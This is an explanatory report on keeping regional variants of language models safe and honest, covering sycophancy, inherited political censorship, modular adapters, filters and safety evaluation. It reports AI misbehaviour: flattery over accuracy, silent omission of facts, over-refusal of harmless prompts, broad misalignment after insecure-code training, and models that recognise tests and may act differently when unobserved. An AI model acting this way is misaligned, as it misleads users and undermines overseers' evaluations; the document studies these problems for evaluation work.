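Sycophancy is the tendency to please users at the expense of accuracy, for example by abandoning a correct answer when they object. *Don't Blame The Preferences* (2026) challenges the common explanation that it comes from preference training, in which human judges may reward flattering replies. The paper identifies a direction for sycophancy in the activations of three open models and measures how strongly each training dataset activates it. In two of the three model families, instruction data and preference data activated it about equally on average. But there was far more instruction data, and for every model the four datasets that activated the direction most strongly were instruction sets.

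This matters for regional models because their developers add the most examples of conversation during instruction training. SEA-LION v3, for example, was trained partly on replies written by other companies' models. If those models flatter their users, the variant could learn to do it too.

The amount of data also matters. *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (2026) reports that even neutral preference data can make a model more sycophantic. It took at least 75,000 examples to make a model as sycophantic as the fully trained one, and removing over 70 per cent of the dataset made no difference. A small regional adapter trained on a few thousand neutral preference pairs would probably not become sycophantic this way, but a model given a full round of preference training could, and filtering out a few bad examples wouldn't prevent it.

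Adapters can also reduce sycophancy. In *Mitigating LLM sycophancy with RL-based fine-tuning* (2026), an adapter for SmolLM, a small open model, lowered the sycophancy rate from 24 to 1 per cent on 100 test items. The training data included each question with and without a context that might sway the model, and the target was the correct answer in both versions. A regional team could make such data in its own language quite cheaply. It would first have to test whether the problem exists in that language, because these experiments don't show whether an adapter for Thai or Japanese makes a model more deferential. The risk seems real if the polite replies in the adapter's training data avoid contradicting people.

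### Omissions that follow a government's line

Under OpenAI's consumer rules, a model may leave out information to comply with a law if it tells the user that something is missing. Researchers have mostly studied cases where the model doesn't tell the user, especially in Chinese models, whose developers must by law restrict content that threatens state power or national unity.

Noels, Bied and colleagues (2025), in *What Large Language Models Do Not Talk About*, asked 14 Western, Chinese and Russian models about political figures in the six official UN languages. They distinguished hard censorship, such as refusals and canned denials, from soft censorship, where the model leaves out or plays down key facts. They found censorship in models from all three groups, mostly tailored to the provider's domestic audience. A model typically showed one kind or the other, so a test that counts only refusals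 would miss many omissions.

In *R1dacted*, Naseh, Chaudhari and colleagues (2025) collected 10,030 English questions that DeepSeek's reasoning model R1 censored but three American models had not flagged as harmful. R1 openly refused 2.7 per cent of them. For the rest, it skipped its usual reasoning and gave a stock answer favourable to China. When the researchers translated the questions, R1 censored 99.6 per cent in Chinese, 81.3 per cent in Korean and 61.2 per cent in Farsi. A base model's omissions may therefore look milder in a regional language than they are in English.

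A model that refuses requests about China may be avoiding all politics, so a fair test needs comparable requests about other countries. Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *What a Model Refuses, a State Fears*, gave ten models the same political requests set in China, in a foreign country or in a fictional place. The Chinese models refused considerably more often when the setting was China. Their refusals also depended more on whether a request could help people organise than on whether it criticised the government, and they even refused to help with peaceful pro-government rallies. *InfoOps Bench* (2026) found that DeepSeek V4 Flash complied with 96 per cent of harmless political requests but only 18 per cent of those based on claims critical of China that appear in mainstream reporting. Claude Opus 5 complied with 70 per cent of the first group and 83 per cent of the second, so its caution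 wasn't specific to China.

### Whether variants inherit the omissions

A variant can inherit an omission only if it is in the model's weights rather than in a filter that the provider runs around the model. When Naseh and colleagues ran Alibaba's QwQ-32B themselves, it openly refused only 13 of their 10,030 questions. The same model was much stricter on Alibaba's website, but variants built on the downloaded QwQ don't include the website's extra filter. R1's censorship was present in the downloaded weights. However, *Auditing Proprietary Alignment in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that a version of R1 hosted by Amazon answered questions on China much as other companies' models did, so the way a provider runs a model can also affect its answers.

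The best evidence from real regional variants comes from *Guided Intelligence*, a China Media Project report by Colville, Yang and colleagues. They tested models from ten companies, some Chinese and some built on Chinese models, and found none completely free of official Chinese messaging. One was a Japanese model that the company Abeja had built on Qwen 2.5. When it was asked in Japanese about human rights in Xinjiang, its answer switched to Chinese, named Alibaba Cloud as the model's developer, and expressed an inclination to support the Chinese government's position. When a question used only the Japanese name for the disputed Senkaku Islands, the answer acknowledged that Japan occupied them. When the question also included the Chinese name, Diaoyu, the answer called them Chinese territory since ancient times.

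NurAI, a Malaysian model for Muslim users, is built on DeepSeek V3. When asked in English about the history of Taiwan "as its own country", it gave a balanced answer, but when the question contained a misplaced apostrophe, it gave the Chinese government's official position. In Malay and Indonesian, it described China's international reputation only in positive terms.

Colville and colleagues asked each question only about three times and didn't calculate rates. They also don't describe any Japanese answers from Qwen 2.5, so we can't tell how much Abeja's training removed from or added to its behaviour. Their findings still show that local adaptation doesn't reliably remove a parent model's political slant.

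Results for distilled models are more mixed. In distillation, a developer trains one model on the outputs of another, so the new model need not contain any of the other's weights. DeepSeek used about 800,000 examples to distil R1 into six smaller Qwen and Llama models. Naseh and colleagues gave these models the questions that R1 had censored, and the models censored only 0.15 to 0.30 per cent of them. But in *Discovering Forbidden Topics in Language Models*, Rager, Wendler and colleagues (2025) found that DeepSeek-R1-70B, apparently the largest of the six, refused to discuss many China-related topics that Llama 3.3 70B would discuss.

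Rager and colleagues had the model itself list sensitive topics, and counted a topic as refused if at least half of six requests about it failed. Naseh and colleagues used a fixed list of questions, mostly from Reddit and Twitter. This difference in method probably doesn't explain the whole disagreement, because both teams covered subjects such as Taiwan and Tiananmen Square.

In July 2026, the company CTGT distilled DeepSeek V4 Flash and found that the new model didn't inherit the original's censorship. According to Semafor, the original answered that there was no evidence of detention camps for Uyghurs, while the distilled model described "internment-type facilities". CTGT used 152 pairs of prompts but tested only one pair of models. It also sells distilled models, though it says those aren't based on Chinese ones. But the China Media Project (2025) found that Bespoke-Stratos-32B, another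 model derived from DeepSeek's work, called for respect for differing views on Taiwan and then immediately asserted that the island belongs to China. Whether a distilled model keeps the censorship probably depends largely on whether its training examples include slanted answers.

Honesty also depends on whether a developer starts from a pretrained or a finished model. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) describes training the pretrained Qwen 2.5 to reproduce the finished version's activations on harmless text. The two models' activations then matched on nearly everything else except politically sensitive questions about China. Llama 2 showed no such exception under the same procedure. This suggests that Alibaba introduced much of Qwen's special treatment of these subjects after pretraining. A regional developer who starts from the pretrained version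 may avoid that treatment, but also loses the finished model's refusals.

Regional text can also introduce new slants. Fortune (2026) reports an experiment that trained Llama 2 13B on 6,400 news items scripted by the Chinese state. The retrained model's answers were more favourable to Beijing than the original's nearly 80 per cent of the time. The researchers chose Llama 2 because its training data contained hardly any such material. Many regional projects use national news for continued pretraining. In a country where the government controls the press, this could make a model less honest about politics even if nobody intended it.

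### Training the omissions out

Perplexity's *R1 1776* is the best-known attempt to remove political censorship from a finished model. Perplexity, an American AI search company, identified about 300 censored topics and retrained R1 using 40,000 prompts in several languages. It then tested the retrained model on more than 1,000 examples and found that it had kept its reasoning ability.

Naseh and colleagues confirmed that R1 1776 censored none of their 10,030 questions. They also compared 600 of its answers with uncensored answers they had obtained from the original R1. GPT-4.1 judged the original's answer more accurate in 58 per cent of cases, and OpenAI's o3 did so in 62.5 per cent. In one example, R1 1776 wrongly described the dissident Qin Yongmin as a student leader in the 1989 protests and a co-author of Charter 08, a democracy manifesto that he had only signed. The comparison doesn't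 give an error rate, since a judge could prefer one of two accurate answers. Still, it suggests that a model can learn to discuss a forbidden subject without learning the facts about it, and then invent them. The repaired Sailor2 had a similar weakness with misinformation.

Rager and colleagues found another weakness in the 70-billion-parameter version of R1 1776. At full precision, it answered questions on all the China-related topics they tried. After quantisation to eight bits, which rounds the weights to save memory, it refused to answer questions on ten groups of topics, including Tiananmen Square. An engineer at Perplexity confirmed that the company had evaluated the full-precision model but was serving the quantised one to customers. Perplexity had fixed the problem by April 2025. The retraining had evidently suppressed the refusals without removing them, since rounding the weights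 brought them back. A ministry that compresses a retrained model to fit its own hardware should repeat the tests on the compressed version.

A model that no longer refuses can still give slanted answers. Colville and colleagues report that versions of DeepSeek still steered users towards official positions after other developers had removed the refusals. *Information Suppression in Large Language Models* (2025) found that R1, accessed through DeepSeek's own service, rarely refused outright but often omitted or altered sensitive material. To detect such omissions, a developer has to check which facts the answer should have contained.

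### Whether one local rule affects other subjects

A government may want to change a model's answers on only one subject, but the training could affect its answers on others too. Betley and colleagues reported in 2025 that GPT-4o, after being trained to write insecure code without warning the user, gave malicious or deceptive answers to questions unrelated to code. This didn't happen when users in the training examples asked for insecure code for a legitimate reason, such as a class on computer security.

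Naseh and colleagues ran an experiment that much more closely resembles adding a local rule. They trained the seven-billion-parameter Qwen 2.5 on 1,000 reasoning examples plus a few of R1's stock answers about Taiwan. With ten stock answers, the model censored its answers to 82 per cent of 200 new questions about Taiwan, and with 30 it censored 95.5 per cent. Replacing the ten stock answers with a fixed refusal raised the rate from 82 to 98.5 per cent. Scores on mathematics and science tests barely fell, so a developer who checked only capability would not have noticed the censorship.

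As the researchers added more answers about Taiwan to the training data, the model also censored more questions on ten other China-related subjects. It began to skip its reasoning on ordinary questions about biology, chemistry and physics too, though its answers weren't necessarily wrong. It had apparently learned the form of R1's censored answers as well as their content.

None of this amounts to the broad malice that Betley and colleagues described, and another experiment suggests that training in one kind of dishonesty need not lead to it. In *Sycophancy Towards Researchers Drives Performative Misalignment* (2026), researchers trained four GPT-OSS and Qwen models of 20 to 235 billion parameters to be sycophantic. Scores for other bad behaviour, including deception and compliance with harmful requests, rose by less than five percentage points. However, the models became better at noticing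 that they were being tested, and the improvement was statistically significant in three of them. Low scores are less reassuring from such models, which may behave differently when they don't suspect a test.

A developer who trains a variant to follow a rule about one historical event should therefore also test it on neighbouring events, other countries' history and ordinary questions. In the Taiwan experiment, the model learned to omit facts without saying so, which OpenAI's consumer rules forbid. The security-class result gives some reason to hope that omissions the model discloses would spread less to other topics, but neither experiment tested that.

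## Building a variant from separate modules

A developer who serves ten languages and eight legal systems may need as many as 80 regional variants. Instead of training each one, the developer could train ten language modules, eight local-law modules and one safety module, and build each variant from one module of each kind. If a country amended its election law, the developer would have to retrain only one module. If the modules did not affect one another, the developer could also test all 19 separately and release any combination without further tests.

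Early modular systems added small layers, called adapters, to a model. *Analysis of AdvFusion* (2025) explains that developers trained a language adapter by having the model fill in hidden words in unlabelled text, and a task adapter on examples of the task. The language adapter's output could then be the task adapter's input. With LoRA, developers usually add the modules' weight changes together. This is simpler, but a law module, for example, may then have to work in a model quite different from the one it was trained in.

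### Why separate updates might not interfere

The main argument for modules is that random updates to a large matrix are almost orthogonal (at right angles), so adding one neither cancels nor strengthens the other. Two random updates to a 4,096 × 4,096 matrix typically have a cosine similarity of about 1/4,096, or 0.00024. *LoRI* (2025) describes adapters designed to be approximately orthogonal and argues that the interference left after merging them is bounded and typically minor.

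Trained updates are often nearly orthogonal, even though they aren't random. The two updates in the Gemma case study had a cosine similarity of 0.011. In *Efficient Modular Learning through Naive LoRA Summation*, Cao, Truong and Lizarraga (2025) trained adapters for mathematics, medicine and finance on GPT-2 Small, an old model with 117 million parameters. The average cosine similarity between any two adapters was 0.05 to 0.07.

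### Safety training in its own adapter

Two studies from 2025 suggest that safety is a good candidate for a separate module. *Decoupling Safety into Orthogonal Subspace* describes adapters trained only on 4,000 jailbreak prompts with safe answers. For comparison, the researchers updated all the weights, once with the same 4,000 examples and once with 12,000 general examples added. The table shows the percentage of jailbreaks that succeeded in one test and the models' scores on a general knowledge exam and 500 mathematics problems.

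| Parent | Safety training | Successful jailbreaks | Knowledge | Mathematics |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 7B | none added | 40.05 | 70.4 | 71.2 |
| | all weights, safety data | 0.05 | 67.2 | 60.4 |
| | all weights, safety and general data | 16.25 | 68.8 | 61.4 |
| | adapter, safety data | 7.80 | 69.5 | 70.2 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | none added | 18.30 | 54.5 | 45.8 |
| | all weights, safety data | 0.05 | 9.3 | 32.6 |
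| | all weights, safety and general data | 15.30 | 63.4 | 42.0 |
| | adapter, safety data | 0.45 | 53.5 | 45.6 |
| Mistral 7B | none added | 56.70 | 56.8 | 10.0 |
| | all weights, safety data | 0.00 | 6.3 | 0.4 |
| | all weights, safety and general data | 29.35 | 55.5 | 14.4 |
| | adapter, safety data | 7.15 | 53.4 | 12.6 |

The adapter made all three models much harder to jailbreak. Qwen and Llama lost almost no ability, though Mistral lost about three points on the exam. Updating all the weights on safety data alone stopped nearly every jailbreak, but it badly damaged Llama and Mistral, which often refused harmless requests. The adapters avoided the worst of this damage. Exam questions rarely sound dangerous, though, so the scores don't show how the models respond to harmless requests that sound dangerous.

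The researchers attribute the result to orthogonality, meaning that the safety adapters' main directions barely overlap with the parent's. They compared each safety adapter's eight main input directions with those of the parent's weight matrix and found similarities mostly below 0.1, versus over 0.4 after full training. But the comparison covers only eight of the thousands of directions in a parent's matrix. It also involves no second adapter, so it can't show whether a safety adapter would interfere with one for Thai. Adapters trained on finance and code overlapped more with the parent's main directions and did more damage to general ability. A local-law module would probably behave more like the finance adapter than the safety one.

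Xue and Mirzasoleiman (2025), in *LoRA is All You Need for Safety Alignment of Reasoning LLMs*, trained refusal adapters for three reasoning models distilled from DeepSeek's R1, with 7, 8 and 14 billion parameters. They tested the models on 310 harmful requests and on mathematics, science and programming. The adapters made the models about as safe as full fine-tuning did, while keeping most of the reasoning ability that was lost with full fine-tuning. A rank-1 adapter was enough. In the largest model, changing only 16 middle layers out of 48 worked nearly as well as changing them all.

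The same method failed on Qwen 2 Instruct with 1.5 billion parameters, where the adapter gave no good balance between safety and ability. Xue and Mirzasoleiman explain this with a simplified mathematical model in which an adapter does little harm if the existing ability is spread over many directions. They suppose that reasoning is spread this way, but that following simple instructions is less so. Qwen's small size could explain the failure equally well. Their analysis also assumes that the old and new tasks depend on orthogonal parts of the input, which is close to what a developer of separate modules would need to prove.

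In both studies, the researchers trained the safety adapter on the same model that would later use it. The results show that safety training fits into a small module, but leave open whether that module still works once the model also has a language module.

### The term that separate tests miss

For one small update δ, the safety loss changes by roughly gᵀδ + ½ δᵀHδ, where g is the slope of the loss at the parent's weights and H its curvature. For two updates added together, the change is

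(gᵀδ_1 + ½ δ_1ᵀHδ_1) + (gᵀδ_2 + ½ δ_2ᵀHδ_2) + δ_1ᵀHδ_2

Testing each module alone measures the corresponding bracket but not the last term, the cross term. The cross term is the sum of ½ δ_1ᵀHδ_2 and ½ δ_2ᵀHδ_1, which come from multiplying out the square and are equal because H is symmetric.

Suppose a model has two weights, and its safety loss has zero slope and a curvature of 100 for the first weight and 1 for the second. The developer accepts any increase in safety loss up to 1.2.

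| Module | Update | Calculation | Increase in safety loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language | (0.1, 0.1) | ½ × (100 × 0.1² + 1 × 0.1²) | 0.505 |
| Law | (0.1, −0.1) | ½ × (100 × 0.1² + 1 × 0.1²) | 0.505 |
| Both | (0.2, 0) | ½ × 100 × 0.2² | 2.0 |

Each module passes on its own, and the sum of their loss increases, 1.01, is also within the limit. The pair fails because the cross term adds 100 × 0.1 × 0.1 − 1 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.99, which brings the total to 2.00. This happens even though the two updates are orthogonal (0.1 × 0.1 − 0.1 × 0.1 = 0). Reversing the signs of the law module's update would keep them orthogonal but change the cross term to −0.99, so the pair would increase the loss by only 0.02.

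Cosine similarity can't predict the cross term because it weights every direction equally, whereas the cross term multiplies each direction by its curvature. Suppose each update's component along one very sensitive direction is a tenth of the update's length, and the updates don't overlap anywhere else. Their cosine similarity is then 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.01, about the same as in the Gemma case study, even though both push the same way along the direction that matters most for safety. *Interference Bounds and Merge-Aware Training Dynamics for Composable Fine-Tuned Models* (Moayedikia, 2026) makes the same point with an example where orthogonal updates fail and strongly overlapping ones combine well. That example measures the loss from each fine-tuned model, not from the parent, so its formula differs from the one above.

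Putting the modules in different layers doesn't remove the problem either. If a language module changes only layer 5 and a safety module changes only layer 20, they share no weights and their cosine similarity is zero. But the output of layer 5 eventually reaches layer 20. In the simplest such network, the output is w_1 × w_2 × input. If both weights start at 1, raising either one to 1.5 increases the output by half. Raising both multiplies it by 2.25, which is more than the doubling you would get by adding the two separate increases.

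For a safety module, the cross term describes how a language module changes its effect. The safety module lowers the safety loss by moving the weights down the slope g. Once a language module is in place, the slope is approximately g + Hδ_1, and the same movement may lower the loss less or even raise it. The sensitive directions can shift too. Springer and colleagues similarly criticise defences that keep an update away from sensitive directions, because they protect only the directions found at the start of training.

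### Putting a limit on the cross term

To limit the cross term, a developer has to measure curvature along each update. If no direction has negative curvature, the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality gives

|δ_1ᵀHδ_2| ≤ √(δ_1ᵀHδ_1 × δ_2ᵀHδ_2)

*Model Merging on Loss Landscape* (2026) uses this inequality to bound a similar term in the error of a merged model. If the slope is also zero, and the two modules alone increase the loss by c_1 and c_2, the pair can increase it by at most (√c_1 + √c_2)². In the example this bound is 2.02, just above the actual increase of 2.0. For three modules that each increase the loss by c, the bound is 9c, so each module alone may add only a ninth of the total increase allowed.

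The zero-slope condition is met when the loss is measured as divergence from the parent model's answers. All the modules also need testing on the same prompts, in every language the variant will support.

The developer could also estimate the cross term directly by calculating the slope of the safety loss in the parent, adding a small fraction of δ_1 to the weights, and calculating the slope again. The difference between the two slopes, divided by the fraction, is approximately Hδ_1, and multiplying that by δ_2 gives the cross term. Doing this once for each of the 19 modules would cover every pair. It would be a good way to find dangerous combinations early, but the estimate still depends on the updates being small.

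Estimates that need less computation haven't worked well. Moayedikia fine-tuned BERT, a small older language model, on four classification tasks, merged the results in pairs and tried to predict how much each merge would raise the loss. Predictions that estimated curvature from statistics the training software already keeps had a rank correlation of 0.30 with the actual increase. The squared distance between the merged and fine-tuned weights, which ignores curvature, did better at 0.39. The curvature estimate may have been too crude, or the second-order formula may not hold for these models. Even in a statistical model with 15 parameters, where Moayedikia could calculate the curvature exactly, the formula had a median error of 22 per cent when an update was added at full strength.

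### What happened when researchers combined modules

Most experiments with combined adapters have measured ability. Cao and colleagues added adapters together in GPT-2 Small and compared the result with a single adapter trained on all the same data. They measured perplexity, which is higher when a model predicts text less well. Compared with the single adapter, perplexity was 9 per cent lower for mathematics and medicine combined, 28 per cent higher for finance and medicine, and 50 per cent higher for all three. The results varied this much even though the adapters were all nearly orthogonal, but GPT-2 Small is too weak a model for the percentages to mean much today.

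In *PermDoRA*, Sivaramakrishnan, Kombaiah Seetha and colleagues (2026) combined adapters for different fields of knowledge on Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B, and concluded that orthogonality is a weak predictor of how well a combination works. However, their combined Llama models answered only about 0.5 per cent of the questions correctly with either merging method, so the test could hardly have revealed a difference. *Rethinking Inter-LoRA Orthogonality in Adapter Merging* (Zhang, Ding and colleagues, 2025) provides some independent support for the conclusion. Zhang, Ding and colleagues forced adapters for concepts such as an object and a style to be strictly orthogonal, but the merged model still didn't keep the concepts properly separate.

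Language and task modules have combined better. *Middle-Layer Representation Alignment for Cross-Lingual Transfer in Fine-Tuned LLMs* (2025) reports that averaging a task adapter with a separately trained adapter, which brings a model's processing of different languages closer together, gave gains comparable to training both together. *GRASP LoRA* (2026) compares ways of merging an English adapter with an Arabic or Chinese one on Llama 3 8B, tested on summarization and question answering. Some of these methods train the merged adapter further on the new language, so they don't rely on addition alone. *Localizing Cross-Lingual Generalization in Parameter Space* (2026) assigns language training and task training to different layers of one adapter, but runs both at the same time. These evaluations cover ordinary tasks and don't test whether refusals change.

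*PALETTE* (Tan, Song and colleagues, 2026) proposes adapters that adjust a model's refusal policy by subject area for authorised professionals, and that a provider can combine.

Shin and Hwang (2026) report the most relevant safety measurements in *Layer-wise Swapping for Generalizable Multilingual Safety*. They trained one copy of Llama 3.1 8B Instruct on about 2,000 English safety examples and other copies on 70,000 to 80,000 ordinary examples in Korean, Bengali, Swahili or Telugu. They combined the safety copy with each of the other copies. They updated all the weights during training, so their modules were much larger than adapters.

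The table gives the percentage of harmful requests in each language that got unsafe answers. The "expected" column shows what the rate would be if the changes caused by the two kinds of training added up, and the next column shows the measured rate after the researchers added the two task vectors.

| Language | Parent | Language training | Safety training | Expected from both | Task vectors added | Layer-wise merge |
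|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Korean | 37.8 | 57.9 | 11.8 | 31.9 | 22.5 | 12.8 |
| Bengali | 42.8 | 50.0 | 20.0 | 27.2 | 34.0 | 31.2 |
| Swahili | 55.9 | 58.5 | 33.4 | 36.0 | 44.8 | 48.8 |
| Telugu | 47.4 | 49.3 | 31.5 | 33.4 | 38.1 | 32.6 |

The combined model was about nine points safer than expected in Korean and five to nine points less safe than expected in the other languages. These gaps measure the cross term only roughly, because percentages of unsafe answers don't add up the way losses do and the merge may have scaled the task vectors. Still, a developer who tested the two parts separately would have predicted the wrong rate in all four languages.

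In the last column, Shin and Hwang chose between the two updates layer by layer, keeping whichever had changed the layer unusually far for that model and averaging the two where neither stood out. The average rate was 31.4 per cent, compared with 34.9 for adding the task vectors and 38.7 for training one model on both kinds of data. So merging separate models can work better than training one model on both kinds of data, although all these merges were less safe on average than the safety model alone, at 24.2 per cent.

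The results for Qwen 3 8B were less encouraging. English safety training lowered its rate of unsafe answers in English from 21.9 to 1.9 per cent, but the Swahili rate rose slightly, from 72.9 to 75.8 per cent, and none of the merges brought it below the parent model's. A second judge model gave far lower Swahili rates but showed the same pattern. An English safety module therefore can't be relied on for every language. Aakanksha and colleagues included safety examples in each of the single-language models they merged, which is probably the better design.

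None of these experiments included a module for local law.

### Keeping local rules out of the weights

A developer can avoid the cross term by leaving the weights unchanged and, for example, giving the model a written policy with every request. The policy can state which country's law applies, which topics need special handling and how to mark an omission. A regulator can read it and compare it with last month's version, which is impossible with a file of weight changes. But the policy works only as well as the model follows instructions, and the model may follow them badly in a language it was barely trained on. Long policies may also contain conflicting rules, and users may get the model to ignore the policy. On a hosted service, the provider decides how much of the policy a ministry may edit, while anyone who runs downloaded weights can delete it.

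Retrieval is better suited to legal facts. A search system finds relevant passages of local law and adds them to the prompt, so the model can answer from the current text and cite it. This adapts what the model says about the law to the region, but may not change how the model behaves. For example, the model might be given a passage that bans a chemical and still explain how to make it. The search may also return a repealed version of a law or miss an exception in another statute. Whoever maintains the document collection can change the answers without changing the model. If they quietly removed a law, the model could leave it out of an answer with no sign that anything was missing.

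The third option is a regional filter, a separate model that checks requests before they reach the main model and answers before they reach the user. In *SEA-Guard*, Tasawong, Ngui and colleagues (2026) built filters with four, eight and 12 billion parameters for eight languages used in Southeast Asia. They had a SEA-LION model write prompts on 53 cultural topics and four models answer them. Another model classified each example ten times, and the average decided whether it was labelled safe, sensitive or harmful. After removing examples that a simple word count could classify, they had 870,000 per language. Thirty-two native speakers checked 100 examples each and judged 8 per cent of the examples to be poor in both writing and labelling. Most of these poor examples were in Burmese.

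On the team's own test of Southeast Asian content, the largest filter scored 79.5 for requests and 75.2 for answers, on a scale where 100 means ranking every harmful item above every harmless one. Google's ShieldGemma scored 75.1 and 55.2, so the improvement was mainly in checking answers. A regional filter may still not suit every country in the region. Tasawong and colleagues mention that people bathe Buddha images at the start of the Songkran festival in Myanmar but at the end in Thailand, so advice that is right in one country may be inappropriate in the other.

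Unlike a weight module, a filter that only blocks answers can't increase the share of harmful answers that reach users. If a model answers 10 per cent of harmful requests and the filter misses a fifth of those answers, users get answers to 2 per cent of harmful requests. But mistakes on harmless requests can add up. If the model refuses 5 per cent of them and the filter blocks answers to 5 per cent, up to 10 per cent go unanswered. The filter may also miss more harmful answers than it did in tests if it has the same weaknesses as the main model. This is a real possibility when SEA-Guard checks a SEA-LION variant, because SEA-Guard's two smaller versions were built from SEA-LION models.

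A filter can't supply a fact that an answer leaves out, so it does little for honesty. It also isn't part of the weights, so people who download the model don't get it. Alibaba's stricter filter for QwQ, for example, applied only on its website. Still, *BYOL* suggests that filters for single languages or small language families could be easier to control than further safety training.

| Design | Can localise | Cannot localise | Main failures | Who can change it |
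|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weight modules | language, style, refusal habits | rules that change often | interactions between modules | anyone able to train and install weights |
| Written policy | rules, tone, labels for omissions | language ability | the model misreads or ignores a rule | whoever controls the instructions |
| Retrieval of local law | legal facts and citations | refusals, reliably | wrong, outdated or missing passages | whoever maintains the documents |
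| Regional filter | what to block | the content of answers it lets through | missed harm, needless blocking | whoever runs the service |

Local law is the weakest candidate for a weight module. If an election law changes, a developer can edit a written policy and test it the same day. Retraining a law module would take longer, and the developer would have to retest it with all ten language modules. But language ability has to be in the weights, and the Swahili results suggest training it together with safety examples in the same language.

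## Measuring a safety change between parent and variant

Whatever method was used to build a regional variant, the most direct way to check whether it has kept its parent's safety behaviour is to give both models the same requests and compare their answers. The comparison is fair only if nothing but the models differs, so both need the same instructions, sampling settings and numerical precision, and each needs the conversation markers it learned in training. The parent should be the exact file the adaptation started from, and the variant should be the exact file people will use, after any merging or compression.

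A minimum comparison has these parts:

| Include | To detect |
|---|---|
| Harmful prompts in English and the regional language, some translated and some written locally | weaker or stronger refusals |
| Harmless prompts that resemble the harmful ones | over-refusal |
| Honesty items | invented facts, flattery and hidden omissions |
| A coherence check | a damaged model that only looks safe or unsafe |
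| Two judge models, and native speakers who check a sample | labelling errors |
| Several random seeds | differences due to chance |

The honesty items need separate scoring because a judge model that looks for harm won't flag a wrong date. One set should mix answerable and unanswerable questions and be scored by the refusal gap. In another set, the user disputes the model's correct answers, and the score is the share of them that the model abandons. For politically sensitive topics, local experts should list the facts a complete answer would contain before they see either model's answer.

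### Answers that make no sense

Fine-tuning can damage a model so much that its safety score means little, as happened with the models that Vishnubhotla and colleagues trained on multiple-choice or yes-or-no questions. In one prompt, the user had murdered a friend and wanted to destroy the evidence. The eight-billion-parameter Llama parent declined but then gave tips anyway, while a variant trained on yes-or-no questions replied "FALSE", which is no help in committing a crime. Llama Guard 3 labelled many incoherent replies unsafe, probably because its own training contained nothing like them.

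A judge that looks for compliance could easily make the opposite mistake and rate the damaged variant as safer than its parent.

Vishnubhotla and colleagues recommend always measuring the perplexity of the answers alongside their safety. They measured it with GPT-2, which would be a poor choice for Thai or Estonian because it was trained mainly on English. A model that repeats one sentence over and over can also get a good perplexity score, because repetition is easy to predict.

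*How I Aligned Your Model* deals with this more directly. It removes empty answers, repetition loops and echoes of the prompt before judging, and reports how many answers remain. For the 70-billion-parameter Swiss model Apertus, 85.3 per cent remained on one test, and the model got stuck in loops on most Amharic prompts. The compliance rate then covers only the prompts a model could handle, so a developer should report the share of answers that remain for both parent and variant.

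### Two judges, two verdicts

Judges can disagree even when the answers make sense. Vishnubhotla and colleagues scored models trained on Alpaca with Llama Guard 3, which detects harmful content, and with the SORRY-Bench judge, which detects compliance. Compliance rates were generally higher than harmfulness rates, because a model can answer a risky question with harmless general information. For the one-billion-parameter Llama, harmfulness fell between the first and fifth passes through the data while compliance rose overall, so a developer using only one of these judges would have missed one of the two changes.

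Two judges can also differ when they follow the same instructions. Larsen (2025), in *The Instability of Safety*, had a Llama model and a Claude model sort answers into refusal, partial help and full compliance. They agreed on 89.1 per cent of the answers, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.62. Kappa corrects for chance:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

These figures imply a chance agreement of about 71 per cent, which is high because most answers were refusals. The judges disagreed on 11 per cent of answers, which is more than the compliance rate of many models.

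Judge errors do the most damage when they affect the two models differently. Suppose both models really comply with 5 per cent of harmful requests, and the judge catches 90 per cent of those answers. It also wrongly flags 2 per cent of the parent's other answers and 5 per cent of the variant's, because the variant writes more colloquial Thai. The measured rates are then

parent: 0.05 × 0.90 + 0.95 × 0.02 = 6.4 per cent
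variant: 0.05 × 0.90 + 0.95 × 0.05 = 9.3 per cent

The variant seems to have drifted by almost three points, though nothing has changed except its style.

There is good reason to expect such errors in local speech. In *Lost in Localization*, Chua, Tan and colleagues (2025) built RabakBench from 1,341 texts in Singlish, Singapore's English-based creole. Most came from local web forums, either as written or reworded as requests, and language models generated the rest. The team then translated the texts into Chinese, Malay and Tamil, using examples prepared by language professionals to avoid softening the insults.

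Chua and colleagues tested 13 safety classifiers, not chat models. The best had an average F1 score of about 82, and Llama Guard 3 scored 51. Llama Guard 3's score is somewhat unfair, because they generated about a fifth of the texts by trying to fool five classifiers, including that one. WildGuard scored 79 in Singlish but 2 on the same content in Tamil. Most classifiers also treated a Singlish phrase about jumping onto the train tracks, a common way to express frustration, as a serious risk of self-harm.

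Local knowledge is a separate problem from language. SEA-SafeguardBench, by Tasawong and colleagues, includes requests about things one shouldn't do in seven Southeast Asian countries. Models asked to identify the harmful requests scored about 36 points lower on these than on general prompts, in both English and the regional languages. However, only 22 per cent of these requests were harmful, compared with 58 per cent of the general ones. Random guessing would score roughly the share of harmful requests on the measure used, so much of the drop may come from that difference.

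Human checks are essential, but they won't settle every case. Four annotators labelled each of these requests, and more than half ended up as "sensitive", the label for cases without a clear majority. For example, Thai annotators disagreed about whether criticism of the royal family is safe. A developer should report such cases separately, because forcing them into "safe" or "unsafe" could create or hide a difference between the models.

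Hiding the prompt from the judge doesn't solve the problem either. With Llama Guard 3, it cut the share of harmless answers wrongly flagged from 4 to 1 per cent, but raised the share of harmful answers missed from 16 to 26 per cent.

### Harmless twins of harmful prompts

To measure over-refusal, a developer needs harmless prompts that closely match the harmful ones, and *How I Aligned Your Model* describes a way to produce them. The researchers replaced the dangerous words in English harmful prompts with labelled gaps, such as one for an illicit substance. They then translated these templates and filled the gaps with either harmful or harmless details, so the two prompts in each pair have nearly the same wording.

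Testing a model on harmless prompts as well as harmful ones can change the assessment of it. In one test with translated prompts, OpenAI's 20-billion-parameter open model, GPT-OSS, gave unsafe answers to only 0.4 per cent of the harmful prompts but refused 31.8 per cent of the harmless ones.

The researchers also compared an eight-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 with variants trained on their safety data. Instruction training cut unsafe answers from 15.9 to 1.7 per cent but raised refusals of the matching harmless prompts from 4.5 to 14.1 per cent. Preference training then lowered those refusals to 5.3 per cent. On OR-Bench, another test of over-refusal, the final variant refused 24.8 per cent of prompts, compared with 4.6 per cent for its parent. The researchers judged about a fifth of the OR-Bench prompts to be harmful, so some of these refusals were correct.

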